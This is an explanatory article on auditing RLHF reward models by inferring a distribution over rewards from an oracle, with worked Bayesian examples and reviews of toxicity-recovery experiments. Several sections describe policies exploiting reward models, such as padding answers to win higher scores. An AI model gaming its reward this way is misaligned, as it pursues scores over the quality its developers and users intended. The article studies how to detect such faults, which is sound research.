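# Auditing reward models by inferring a distribution over rewards from an oracle

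## What is being audited, and what does the oracle do?

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a score for how good the answer is. It is usually a language model with a new last layer. Developers train language models to produce answers that get high scores. If the scores are wrong, training teaches the wrong behaviour, so researchers look for ways to audit reward models.

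One way to audit a reward model is to compare it with an oracle, a source of judgements that the audit treats as correct. The oracle can be a group of people, a stronger model, a classifier or a program that checks answers exactly. The auditor collects a limited number of the oracle's judgements, works out which scoring rules fit them, and gives each of those rules a probability. The auditor has found an error wherever the reward model contradicts every rule that is at all probable. If the probable rules contradict one another on a case, the auditor needs more judgements to determine the right score before saying anything about the reward model there.

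### How comparisons become a reward

A program can learn Go from its wins and losses, but a conversation has no such score. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe language-model training as a reinforcement-learning problem in which the reward is missing and developers have to construct one from human data.

Developers usually build reward models as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes in three stages. They first train a model to imitate good answers that people have written. They then show annotators two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, because comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. In one example from the survey, the prompt asks who the South African president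 is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, and the annotator preferred the second answer. To turn thousands of such choices into a reward model, developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and adjust the weights until preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. The standard assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores.

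In the third stage, the reward model scores answers in place of the annotators. The language model is treated as a policy, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Training samples answers from the policy and raises the probability of those that score well. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy, typically the language model as it was before this stage. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from the reference and exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving.

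### Misspecified and exploited

Length is the standard example of such a weakness. Annotators pick the longer of two answers somewhat more often than the shorter, sometimes for the good reason that it contains more, so a reward model can match many of their choices by adding points for length. If it does so and the oracle judges answers on correctness, the reward model will rank some padded wrong answers above short correct ones. It is then misspecified, meaning that it ranks some outputs differently from the oracle. It becomes exploited once training has moved a policy towards those outputs, so that the policy gets high scores by padding. These errors do little damage as long as no policy produces the outputs that the reward model gets wrong.

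In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three sets of comparisons and found that the scores correlated with answer length at between 0.55 and 0.72. They then trained policies, built on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, against those reward models. On WebGPT, a set of open-ended questions with human comparisons, the average answer grew from 100 tokens (pieces of words) to 230. To measure how much of the increase in reward came from something other than length, they compared answers of similar length from before and after training. Only 2% of the increase remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on a set of artificial dialogues and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange, so length explained less of the gain on those two sets.

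They also trained a policy without the reward model, rewarding it only for hitting a target length. Simulated judges preferred its WebGPT answers to the starting model's in 56% of cases, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. The judges were language models, which Singhal and colleagues acknowledge may favour length themselves, so the similar results could reflect a fault in the judges as well as in the reward model.

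A longer answer can be a better one, but a more recent case makes it easier to separate length from quality. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the model's average answer on a chat benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a reward rescaled to counter length, the same model reached comparable or better quality at 1,178 tokens. The extra length therefore added little or no quality, as one would expect of padding.

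### Why a good test score does not settle the matter

Developers usually check a reward model by counting how often it scores the preferred answer higher in comparisons held back from training. The reward models of Singhal and colleagues did so 61.5%, 70% and 80% of the time. All three relied heavily on answer length, even though those figures look respectable for a task with noisy labels.

Held-out comparisons come from the same annotators and the same kinds of answers as the training comparisons, so a shortcut that works on one set works on the other. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers had no advantage, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%. Guessing gets 50%, so most of the model's margin over guessing seems to have come from length.

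Newer reward models score better than older ones but have different faults, few of which would be visible in a leaderboard position. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. For a set of school mathematics problems, they prepared a short correct answer (about 171 words on average), a padded version of the same answer (about 477 words) and a wrong answer of ordinary length. A sound reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or padded, but none of the five did. The oldest did no better than chance when the correct answer was short but picked it at a high rate once it was padded. Several of the newer ones marked padded answers down, sometimes so much that they preferred a concise wrong answer. Fein and colleagues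 trace this penalty to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. They also found that accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average when the correct answer opened with an admission of uncertainty.

Another difficulty would remain even if the held-back comparisons were flawless. Training changes the answers that the reward model has to score, and a policy can end up producing kinds of text that weren't in the test. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves this by constructing four cases that are identical on the audit distribution, from which the checked outputs are drawn. Any benchmark computed on that distribution returns the same value in all four cases, even if it has access to the true reward. The cases differ only in the reference policy, yet performance improves in some and worsens in others. The proof rules out a general guarantee from any score computed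 on a fixed pool of outputs, but it is a worst-case construction and doesn't show how often real training runs resemble it.

One response is to make the test harder. For example, *Reward Auditor* (2025) replaces accuracy scoring with statistical inference about how robust a reward model is to realistic perturbations. The approach covered here addresses the earlier question of which reward the oracle's judgements imply.

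### Why a distribution and not one best guess

The auditor begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each candidate reward function before any judgements are made. Each judgement raises the probability of the candidates that predicted it well and lowers the probability of the others. The resulting probabilities are the posterior, or reward posterior.

Suppose an auditor has three candidate rewards. One scores answers only on correctness, one only on length, and one on an equal mix of the two. The auditor has no reason to favour any of them, so each starts with a probability of one third. The oracle judges ten pairs of answers, and in all ten the longer answer is the correct one. If the three candidates predict these choices equally well, the posterior is still a third each. In the eleventh pair, the oracle picks a short correct answer over a long wrong one. Say the correctness candidate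 gave that choice a 90% chance, the mixed candidate 50% and the length candidate 10%. Multiplying each third by these chances and rescaling so that the results add up to one gives a posterior of 60% for correctness, 33% for the mix and 7% for length.

After ten pairs, a method that returns a single best estimate would have picked one of the three rewards, with no sign that the choice was arbitrary. If it had picked length, the auditor would have approved a reward model that rewards padding, whereas if it had picked correctness, the auditor would have rejected the same reward model on the same evidence. The posterior avoids both mistakes because it is still flat, which shows the auditor that more pairs like the eleventh are needed. In *The Alignment Auditor*, the most direct attempt so far to audit language models in this way, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) also criticise earlier methods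 for returning a "single, potentially overconfident, reward estimate".

### Where the idea comes from

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a given reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms for it. They found that a large set of reward functions makes any given behaviour optimal, a problem they called degeneracy, and used a heuristic to choose the reward that best separated the observed behaviour from the alternatives. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead assigned probabilities to the whole set. They drew a small environment in which an agent's behaviour has at least three reasonable explanations, each with the high reward in a different place, and concluded that the data in a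 typical problem cannot support only one answer. Their method treats each action of the observed agent, the "expert", as evidence about its reward, and allows for the expert's mistakes through a separate parameter for how far to trust it to choose well. They mentioned that the expert could itself have been trained by reinforcement learning, as a language model is in RLHF.

In their simulations, with environments of 10 to 1,000 states, they recovered rewards closer to the truth than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. The result deserves some caution, because Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, tried the original procedure in exploratory experiments and got only a small, if consistent, improvement on its starting reward. They also thought its formula linking rewards to actions was ad hoc. They restated the problem as preference elicitation,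 the old problem in decision theory of working out what someone prefers from their choices. On that view, a judgement ("this answer is better") and an action (producing this answer) are both choices that carry information about a reward, and the same statistics can handle either.

### Auditing from labels and auditing from behaviour

An audit can therefore collect its evidence in two ways, and the word "oracle" changes its meaning between them.

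In an audit from labels, the auditor draws some outputs and asks the oracle to judge them. The auditor then infers the reward posterior from the judgements and compares the reward model with it, taking the oracle as the standard. This can reveal misspecification even before anyone trains a policy. Whether it can also catch exploitation depends on which outputs the auditor draws. If a policy exploits the reward model by padding its answers, a sample without padded answers won't show it.

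The judgements can also come from a program. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) builds a test bed from access-control rules with 124,416 possible situations, few enough for a program to list every minimal set of reasons that justifies each decision. This oracle can be used to measure how far a checker that takes less compute is from the truth. The paper points out that nobody measures this distance elsewhere, so a rising reward looks the same whether the policy is improving or cheating.

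In an audit from behaviour, the oracle is the reward that trained a policy, and the evidence is the policy's outputs rather than labels collected for the audit. The auditor gives the same prompt to the trained policy and to the model from before training, and counts the trained policy's answer as the preferred one. From many such pairs, the auditor infers a reward posterior and compares it with the oracle. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou and colleagues use this set-up with a toxicity classifier as the oracle. They train language models to score well on the classifier and test whether its preferences can be inferred from what the models write. A supplementary test uses an existing reward model for helpfulness as the oracle.

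An earlier paper by an overlapping team, *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024), tests a simple version of the procedure. The team used sentences of the form "The [someone] is [adjective]" and trained a 70-million-parameter model with a reward that was positive for polite adjectives and negative for toxic ones. They then tried to infer that reward from the outputs, as a single estimate rather than a distribution. As a classifier, the inferred reward had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90, but its ranking of the samples agreed only moderately with the true one (a rank correlation of 0.40). The team made the inference easier by using non-toxic outputs from the trained model and toxic outputs from the untrained one, so the outputs were already sorted by toxicity. Bou and colleagues describe their pairs as one answer from each model, and treat the trained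 policy as a noisy source of preferences whose answer will sometimes be the worse of the two.

Auditing a model's behaviour can reveal what its training rewarded in practice, including preferences that nobody intended, even when the reward is secret or lost. It cannot show that the reward was good. If the toxicity classifier wrongly penalises every quotation of a slur, training will tend to remove such quotations, and the inferred reward should penalise them too, so it will match the oracle. Only researchers who chose the oracle themselves can make this comparison. An outside auditor without access to the training reward could still compute a posterior from the finished model, but would have nothing to check it against.

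## How is the distribution over rewards computed?

Auditing from labels and auditing from behaviour both produce a list of pairs of texts, with one text in each pair marked as preferred. To infer a posterior over rewards from this list, the auditor needs a family of reward functions, a prior over them and a rule for how a reward produces preferences. Together with the list, these determine the posterior, but in practice the auditor can only approximate it.

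### A weighted sum of fixed features

The family has to be small enough to search. Bou and colleagues use a feature map, written φ, that turns a text into a list of numbers. They take a language model's internal representation of the text, average it over the tokens, put every number on a common scale and then keep the map fixed. The reward of a text o is a weighted sum of these numbers:

R(o) = θ₁φ₁(o) + θ₂φ₂(o) + … + θ_dφ_d(o)

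Only the weights θ are unknown, so a distribution over rewards is a distribution over weights. Because the reward is linear, the gap in reward between two texts depends only on the difference between their features, so each pair enters the calculation as one list of differences, Δφ. However, the reward cannot depend on anything the features leave out, and Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a linear reward is restrictive for complex behaviour.

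### From a reward gap to a choice

As in the training of reward models, the link between rewards and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from a form in which every item has a positive strength, and the chance that a judge picks one item over another is its share of their combined strength. An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. If the strength is e raised to the power of the reward, the chance depends only on the reward gap:

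P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(R(A) − R(B))))

Bou and colleagues call α the temperature and fix it in advance. With α = 1, a gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. With α = 10, a gap of 1 gives more than 99.99%, so a larger α describes a more consistent judge.

Other researchers divide by a temperature instead of multiplying by α. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, infer a simulated user's taste in films from pairwise answers and use a temperature of 0.1, which corresponds to α = 10. Their simulated user always answers consistently, but they soften the rule slightly because the calculation breaks down if any answer has a probability of exactly zero.

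The labels cannot determine α and the weights separately, because doubling one and halving the other leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Fixing α therefore sets the unit in which the audit measures rewards. With a fixed prior on the weights, α also determines how much each label counts, so an auditor who sets it too high will trust the labels too much, including the wrong ones.

The auditor multiplies the probabilities of the individual judgements to get the probability of the whole list. This assumes that the judgements are independent given the weights, so ten nearly identical pairs count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

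### The prior and the posterior

Bou and colleagues use a Gaussian prior with mean zero and the same variance for every weight, so before any evidence, each feature is as likely to count for a text as against it, and no feature is expected to matter more than another. The auditor then updates this prior by multiplying and rescaling, as in the example with three candidate rewards.

Bayes' rule requires the auditor to rescale by dividing by the total over all possible weights, which has no closed formula when a Gaussian prior is combined with the Bradley–Terry curve. A computer can add up this total on a grid when there are two weights, but not when there is one for every dimension of a language model's representation, so the auditor needs an approximation.

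### A worked example

Suppose φ has only two features, quality and length, and the oracle judges 50 pairs of responses. In every pair, the first response is one unit better and one unit longer than the second. The oracle prefers the first response in 45 pairs. Each weight has a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, and α is 1.

The reward gap in every pair is the quality weight plus the length weight, so the judgements depend only on the sum of the weights. Weights of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1 all give the same predictions. Without the prior, the sum that best fits a record of 45 out of 50 is 2.20, which predicts a 90% win rate. The prior lowers the most probable sum to 1.99, which predicts 88%. Because the prior treats the two weights alike, the most probable value of each is half the sum, or 0.997.

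The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on this peak and takes the spread from the curvature there. A sharply curved peak means little uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring the uncertainty of reward models, gives the formula for a linear reward. Each pair adds p(1 − p) multiplied by the products of its feature differences, where p is the predicted chance of the preferred answer, and the prior adds its own precision (one divided by its variance) for each weight. Here p(1 − p) is 0.880 × 0.120, or 0.1055, and the 50 pairs together add 5.28 to every entry of the matrix:

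| Precision | Quality | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 6.28 | 5.28 |
| Length | 5.28 | 6.28 |

The inverse of this matrix contains the variances and covariances of the weights. Each weight has a variance of 0.543, and their covariance is −0.457, a correlation of −0.84. If the quality weight is higher than expected, the length weight is probably lower, because the evidence constrains their sum.

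The posterior is shaped like a long, narrow ridge. Its variance has fallen from 1 to 0.087 in the direction where both weights rise together, but is still exactly 1 in the direction where one weight rises as the other falls by the same amount. More pairs of the same kind would reduce the first variance further but leave the second at 1.

Next, the auditor considers a response that is one unit worse in quality than its rival and three units longer. Its expected reward advantage is three times the length weight minus the quality weight, or 3 × 0.997 − 0.997 = 1.99. The familiar pairs have the same expected advantage, so a method that kept only the best estimate of the weights would predict an 88% chance of winning in both cases.

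The spreads are very different. The advantage in a familiar pair is the sum of two weights, so its variance is 0.173 (twice 0.087) and its standard deviation is 0.42. For the padded response, the variance is 0.543 from the quality weight, plus 9 × 0.543 from the length weight, plus 6 × 0.457 from their covariance, which totals 8.17 and gives a standard deviation of 2.86.

Under this posterior, the padded response has a 76% probability of having the higher reward, whereas the first response in a familiar pair almost certainly has the higher reward. If the reward model under audit scored the padded response two points above the other response, it would match the posterior mean almost exactly, and only the posterior's spread would show that the oracle has never had to choose between quality and length.

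### The mean-field approximation and its objective

The full matrix in the example has four entries, but for a language model with thousands of features it has millions. Bou and colleagues therefore use an approximation that takes less computation, which they fit by variational inference. They consider only distributions in which every weight is an independent Gaussian with its own mean and standard deviation, and look for the one closest to the posterior. The approximation is called "mean-field" because it treats the weights as independent.

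They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as the approximation puts probability where the posterior has little. They cannot compute it directly, because it contains the unknown total from Bayes' rule. Instead they maximise the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. For an approximation q it is

ELBO(q) = E_q[log P(judgements | θ)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

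The first term is high when weights drawn from q make the observed judgements probable. The second is a penalty that grows as q moves away from the prior. The ELBO and the KL divergence from q to the posterior add up to the logarithm of the unknown total. That total doesn't depend on q, so any change to q that raises the ELBO lowers the KL divergence by the same amount.

In each fitting step, the program takes 256 pairs and draws one set of weights from q. It computes how probable the 256 judgements are under those weights, scales the result up to the whole data set and subtracts a penalty for how far q is from the prior. It then adjusts q's means and standard deviations to raise this total. The program builds each draw as the mean plus the standard deviation times random noise, so it can calculate how a small change in either would have altered the total. Bou and colleagues run 3,000 steps.

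### What independence does to the example

*The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) covers the case where the posterior is Gaussian. The best approximation that treats the weights as independent then has the right means, and its variance for each weight is one divided by the corresponding diagonal entry of the posterior's precision matrix. The paper proves that these variances are never too large, and that at least one is too small if any weights are correlated.

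In the example, the variance of each weight becomes 1/6.28, or 0.159, when it should be 0.543. The smaller figure has a meaning of its own: it is the uncertainty that would remain about one weight if the auditor knew the other exactly. Applied to the two comparisons, it changes the standard deviation for the padded response from 2.86 to 1.26 and that for a familiar pair from 0.42 to 0.56. The padded response was almost seven times as uncertain as the familiar pair and is now a little over twice as uncertain. The probability that it has the higher reward goes from 76% to 94%, which an auditor might well accept as settled. (A mean-field fit to the exact posterior, without the Laplace step, would give slightly different figures.)

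The approximation overestimates uncertainty in one direction and underestimates it in another because it cannot represent a ridge. It fits a circle around the peak that is much shorter than the ridge and somewhat wider. The extra width makes the familiar pair look less certain than it should. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) describes this effect. The missing length is more harmful for an audit because it hides uncertainty about comparisons that the oracle has never judged.

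This matters more for a real audit when the weights are strongly correlated or numerous, since Margossian and Saul show that the understatement of variance grows with both. On posteriors that are not Gaussian, they found exceptions for individual weights, but the variances were still too small on average. Li and colleagues give some evidence of the practical effect. Their program learned eight weights from ten answers and then tried to pick the simulated user's favourite among 40 unseen films. It succeeded in 41% of cases with a mean-field posterior and 56% with a nearly exact one, although a score based on the rank of the chosen film differed much less (92.9 against 96.5). The program also chose its own questions, so part of the gap may come from asking worse questions with the mean-field posterior.

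The error also depends on the choice of axes. If the auditor had described the same texts by "quality plus length" and "quality minus length" (scaled to keep the prior the same), the two weights would have been uncorrelated in the posterior and the mean-field approximation would have introduced no error. Bou and colleagues rescale each feature separately, which doesn't remove correlations between features. Rotating the features until their differences are uncorrelated in the labelled pairs would be a precaution that takes little compute, though it would remove the error completely only in simple cases like this one.

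### Using one round's posterior as the next round's prior

The auditor can apply Bayes' rule in stages, using the posterior from one batch of pairs as the prior for the next. If the calculation is exact, the result is the same as if all the pairs had been used at once, whatever their order. Bou and colleagues update in this way over five equal rounds of pairs. After each round, they record the logarithm of the determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, which measures the volume of weight space that the posterior covers. A falling value means the posterior is narrowing.

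One experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, compared the five rounds with a single round. The log-determinant was −897 after five rounds and −196 after one, while the accuracy on pairs was about the same (75.2% and 76.0%). The paper concludes that the rounds make the reward more identifiable. That is hard to accept if both runs used the same pairs, since dividing up the evidence adds no information. The gap could come from the single round having fewer pairs or fewer fitting steps, as each of the five rounds had its own 3,000 steps. The mean-field approximation seems unlikely to be the cause by itself, because in the quality-and-length example, fitting five rounds of ten pairs (with nine wins in each) gives a final variance of 0.149 per weight, close to the 0.159 from a single fit.

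Li and colleagues explain that the shortcut is exact only when each round's posterior belongs to the family of distributions that the approximation allows. In one of their tasks, guessing a secret word from a list of 40, the program can store a probability for every word, so it loses nothing between rounds. A mean-field posterior over correlated weights loses the correlation.

In the example, suppose a second round contains pairs that differ only in quality, enough of them to fix the quality weight at 2. The first round showed that the two weights add up to about 2, so an exact calculation lowers the length weight from 0.997 to 0.15. A mean-field posterior doesn't represent this link between the weights, so it leaves the length weight at 0.997, with the same standard deviation of 0.40 that the exact calculation gives. The auditor then wrongly concludes that the oracle rewards length. A mean-field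 fit to both rounds together would have found the right mean.

Rounds with the same mix of pairs, such as random fifths of one data set, should be less affected by this. The risk is greatest when the auditor chooses later pairs to resolve an ambiguity left by earlier ones, which is the main reason for working in rounds.

### Separating noise from ignorance

The outcome of a comparison can be uncertain under the posterior for two reasons. The two texts may be so close in reward that a judge would often choose either, which is called aleatoric uncertainty, or noise. Or different probable weights may rank the texts differently, which is called epistemic uncertainty. More labels reduce only the epistemic uncertainty.

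Bou and colleagues separate the two with entropy, which measures the uncertainty of a prediction. A yes-or-no prediction has an entropy of 1 bit at 50% and 0 bits at certainty. The auditor first averages the predicted chance over all the weights in the posterior and takes the entropy of that average, which is the total uncertainty. The auditor then takes the entropy of the prediction from each set of weights and averages those entropies, which gives the noise that would remain even if the auditor knew the weights. Subtracting this noise from the total leaves the epistemic part. It equals the mutual information between the weights and the next label, which is how much the auditor should expect to learn about the weights from that label.

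In the example, nearly all plausible weights give the preferred answer in a familiar pair a chance close to 88%, so almost all the uncertainty is noise. For the padded response, weights one standard deviation above the mean predict a win with a chance of more than 99%, while weights one standard deviation below predict 30%. Averaging gives 72%. Measured in bits, the split is as follows:

| Comparison and approximation | Total | Noise | Epistemic |
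|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pair, Laplace | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Padded response, Laplace | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Familiar pair, mean-field | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Padded response, mean-field | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.12 |

The mean-field approximation cuts the epistemic part for the padded response by more than two thirds and raises the noise part, so some of the auditor's uncertainty about the oracle's values now looks like randomness in the oracle's choices. This affects how to interpret one result of Bou and colleagues. When they applied the split to single texts instead of pairs, the total entropy fell only from about 0.64 in the first round to about 0.57 in the last, while the mutual information was low. They attribute the rest of the entropy to ambiguous texts. That may be right, but a mean-field posterior would also produce this pattern if some of the weights were correlated.

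The split also depends on the model of the judge. *RewardUQ* notes that the usual version assumes a fixed reward for each text and treats only the labels as random. Some researchers instead assume that the reward varies between judgements, which moves the predicted chances towards 50% and attributes more of the uncertainty to noise.

An auditor can use the epistemic part to decide what to ask next. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, draw sets of weights from the posterior, compute the mutual information for every candidate pair and ask the judge about the pair with the highest value. In the example, this rule would choose the pair with the padded response over a familiar pair, because the auditor should learn about thirty times as much from its label.

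### Other ways to compute the posterior

An auditor can avoid assuming any shape for the posterior by sampling from it. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods visit each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability, so the samples reveal any ridges in the posterior. The computation required grows quickly with the number of weights. According to Zhou and Biyik, this is why earlier work that chose its questions by sampling kept to simple rewards with few weights. Their method finds a small set of directions in which a neural network's weights can usefully vary, then tracks a Gaussian posterior with correlations within those directions. It was at least as accurate and as well calibrated as four other Bayesian methods, but they tested it only on simulated control tasks, not on language.

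Ensembles are easier to set up. The auditor trains several reward models from different random starting points and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. *RewardUQ* points out that comparisons determine only differences between rewards, so two models can agree on every pair while one scores every text ten points higher than the other. The spread in their scores is then meaningless. A penalty during training that keeps scores centred on zero fixes this.

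*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) also maximises an ELBO, but it places the distribution on the reward of each text instead of on a shared set of weights. After each token of a text, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the reward. The training objective makes the demonstrated text probable, keeps the reward distribution near its prior, and ties the reward for each token to the change in the network's estimate of how valuable the text will be.

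They report better reward models than standard Bradley–Terry training produces, which was their aim. The drawback for an audit is that the network learns to output a standard deviation for a given text instead of deriving it from which comparisons the oracle has judged. It is therefore unclear whether the standard deviation would increase for the padded response in the example.

The Laplace approximation is probably the most practical alternative for an audit. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies it to the last layer of a reward model after ordinary training. *RewardUQ* compared a linear version of the approximation with two kinds of ensemble and with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and measures how much the output changes. The linear version scored best in most settings, but an ensemble scored better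 on one of the three training sets.

That comparison used a common shortcut, leaving out the factor p(1 − p) so that the matrix is quicker to update. In the quality-and-length example, the shortcut would shrink the standard deviation for a familiar pair from 0.42 to 0.14, about a third of the right value, while leaving the long direction of the ridge unchanged. Keeping the factor means recomputing the matrix whenever the weights change, but this is practical for a linear reward. With 2,000 features, the matrix has four million entries, which is tiny compared with the language model that produced the features. The full matrix would also keep the correlations that the mean-field approximation discards.

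## Does the method recover the reward that trained a language model?

Bou and colleagues chose the toxicity classifier that serves as their oracle, so they could check the inferred reward against it. The training reward is the negative of the classifier's toxicity score, so less toxic text gets a higher reward.

### The experiment

They used seven models, ranging from 70 million parameters (Pythia-70M) to 8 billion (Llama-3.1-8B). The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of sentence openings that often lead to offensive continuations. They trained a copy of each model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the usual penalty for diverging from the original model. Each continuation was about 20 tokens, or roughly one sentence.

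The training made the models less toxic, as intended. On a fixed set of high-risk prompts, six of the original models wrote toxic continuations between 12% and 26% of the time, and most of the trained versions did so 2% of the time or less. Pythia-70M changed unusually much during training, so the team also read samples to check that the trained models still wrote coherent text.

They then computed the posterior in five rounds from pairs of continuations, one by the original model and one by the trained model. For each model studied, both the evidence and the features used to express the reward came from that model.

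### What came back

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the inferred reward gives the trained model's text the higher score. A separate test scores texts one at a time to measure how well the inferred reward separates toxic from non-toxic texts. Its main measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen non-toxic text gets a higher inferred reward than a randomly chosen toxic one. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures. The table also covers the supplementary test, in which the oracle was a reward model for helpfulness.

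| Oracle and model | Pairwise accuracy | Single-text AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.752 | 0.832 |
| Toxicity, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.773 | 0.916 |
| Helpfulness, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.725 | 0.70 |
| Helpfulness, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.729 | 0.70 |

For toxicity, the inferred reward matches the oracle fairly well at separating texts, and does so better with the larger model. The gap between the average rewards of toxic and non-toxic texts also grew, from 1.3 to 1.8 standard deviations. Bou and colleagues attribute the improvement to features that separate the two kinds of text more cleanly. That is plausible, but the 8-billion-parameter model also had its own trained policy and its own pairs, so its evidence may have been cleaner too.

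The helpfulness result is much weaker. An AUROC of 0.70 means that when the oracle regards one text as helpful and another as unhelpful, the inferred reward ranks them wrongly three times in ten, and the larger model made no difference. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is also poor. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On single texts, the helpfulness reward scored 0.22 with both models, whereas the toxicity reward scored 0.17 and 0.11. The recovered helpfulness reward is only a little more informative than answering 50%, although Bou and colleagues take the experiment as evidence that the framework extends to subtler preferences.

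One likely reason is that their reward depends only on the continuation. A reader can often recognise a toxic sentence without the prompt, but can't easily tell whether an answer is helpful without knowing the question.

### Recovering a single reward

Two other studies by overlapping teams tried to recover a toxicity reward as a single estimate. Joselowitz and colleagues, who ran the adjective experiment described earlier, also worked with Pythia models of 70 million and 410 million parameters. They used maximum-margin inference, which looks for weights that score every preferred text above its rival by a clear gap, with a heavier penalty for ranking a toxic text above a non-toxic one. They report accuracies of 84.15% for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger, though their abstract gives "up to 85%".

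These percentages look higher than the pairwise accuracies of Bou and colleagues, but they measure the classification of single sentences, and the training data were easier. The method section describes pairs of outputs from before and after training, but the training details describe drawing 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences at each step from a pool of 1,500, taken from the Jigsaw collection of human-labelled online comments. If the pairs were made this way, the reward was learned from human toxicity labels and hardly depended on the trained policy. That would also explain why the inferred rewards matched the labels slightly better than the reward that had trained the policy did, which would be surprising if they came only from the policy's behaviour.

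According to the appendix, the 70-million-parameter version recognised 99.2% of the non-toxic test sentences but only 50% of the toxic ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, that is an accuracy of 74.6%, well below 84.15%. A different threshold or checkpoint might account for the gap.

Joselowitz and colleagues also edited individual sentences to see whether the inferred reward moved in the same direction as the original. When they removed an insult from a complaint about changes to a Wikipedia page, the original reward rose from 1.28 to 4.13. The reward inferred from the larger model rose from −8.74 to −2.27, but the one inferred from the smaller model barely changed, from 1.37 to 1.39. So despite its reasonable average accuracy, the reward inferred from the smaller model missed a kind of change that strongly affects the oracle's score.

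They kept the reward from each of 60 training epochs and found eight that classified about equally well but scored texts quite differently. Some punished toxic text harshly, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. They suggested that a practitioner could pick whichever suited the task. Having several candidates is a problem for an audit, which aims to learn which reward the model was trained on. Bou and colleagues infer a posterior over rewards in response to this problem.

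Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, focus on pairs that the current inferred reward ranks wrongly or nearly ties, which they call failures. Their reward is the sum of two parts. The first is trained on all the pairs, and the second is trained only on the failures and must separate the two members of each pair more clearly. The share of pairs treated as failures starts at 20% and falls to zero, to keep the second part from fitting noise.

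Bou and colleagues used the same toxicity classifier as the oracle, four models with 135 million to 410 million parameters, and 20,000 pairs for each model. One of their two baselines, maximum-entropy inference, fits the same Bradley–Terry curve as the new method but keeps only the best estimate. The table compares this baseline with two versions of the new method on Pythia-410M. The F1 score combines precision and recall. The last column is the distance between the inferred reward and the oracle's after removing differences of scale and starting point, so 0 means the two agree completely.

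| Method | F1 | AUROC | Distance from oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| With failures found from the reward gap | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |
| With failures found from oracle labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |

In Patel and colleagues' table, the version without oracle labels is further from the oracle than the baseline is, although they write that it has the lowest distance. It separates toxic from non-toxic texts best, but its scores match the oracle's less closely than the baseline's do. The version that came closest to the oracle used the oracle's labels to find its own failures, and an auditor of an unknown objective would not have those labels.

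A reward can classify texts well without closely matching the oracle's reward, because classification depends only on which side of a threshold each text falls on. A reward that gave every toxic text −1 and every other text +1 would classify perfectly but lose all the oracle's distinctions between mild and severe toxicity. Good classification is therefore weak evidence that an audit has recovered the oracle's reward, and the AUROC figures of Bou and colleagues have the same limitation.

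The better classification carried over to new data. The version without oracle labels classified 82.5% of 10,000 Jigsaw comments correctly, compared with 77.0% for the baseline. The improvement was largest on insults and obscenity, where the baseline missed many cases.

### Each label names the author

The trained model's text always counts as the preferred one, and the oracle never judges the pair. High pairwise accuracy therefore shows only that the inferred reward distinguishes the two models' texts. It may do so by toxicity or by anything else that training changed, such as sentence length, topic or a tendency to stop early.

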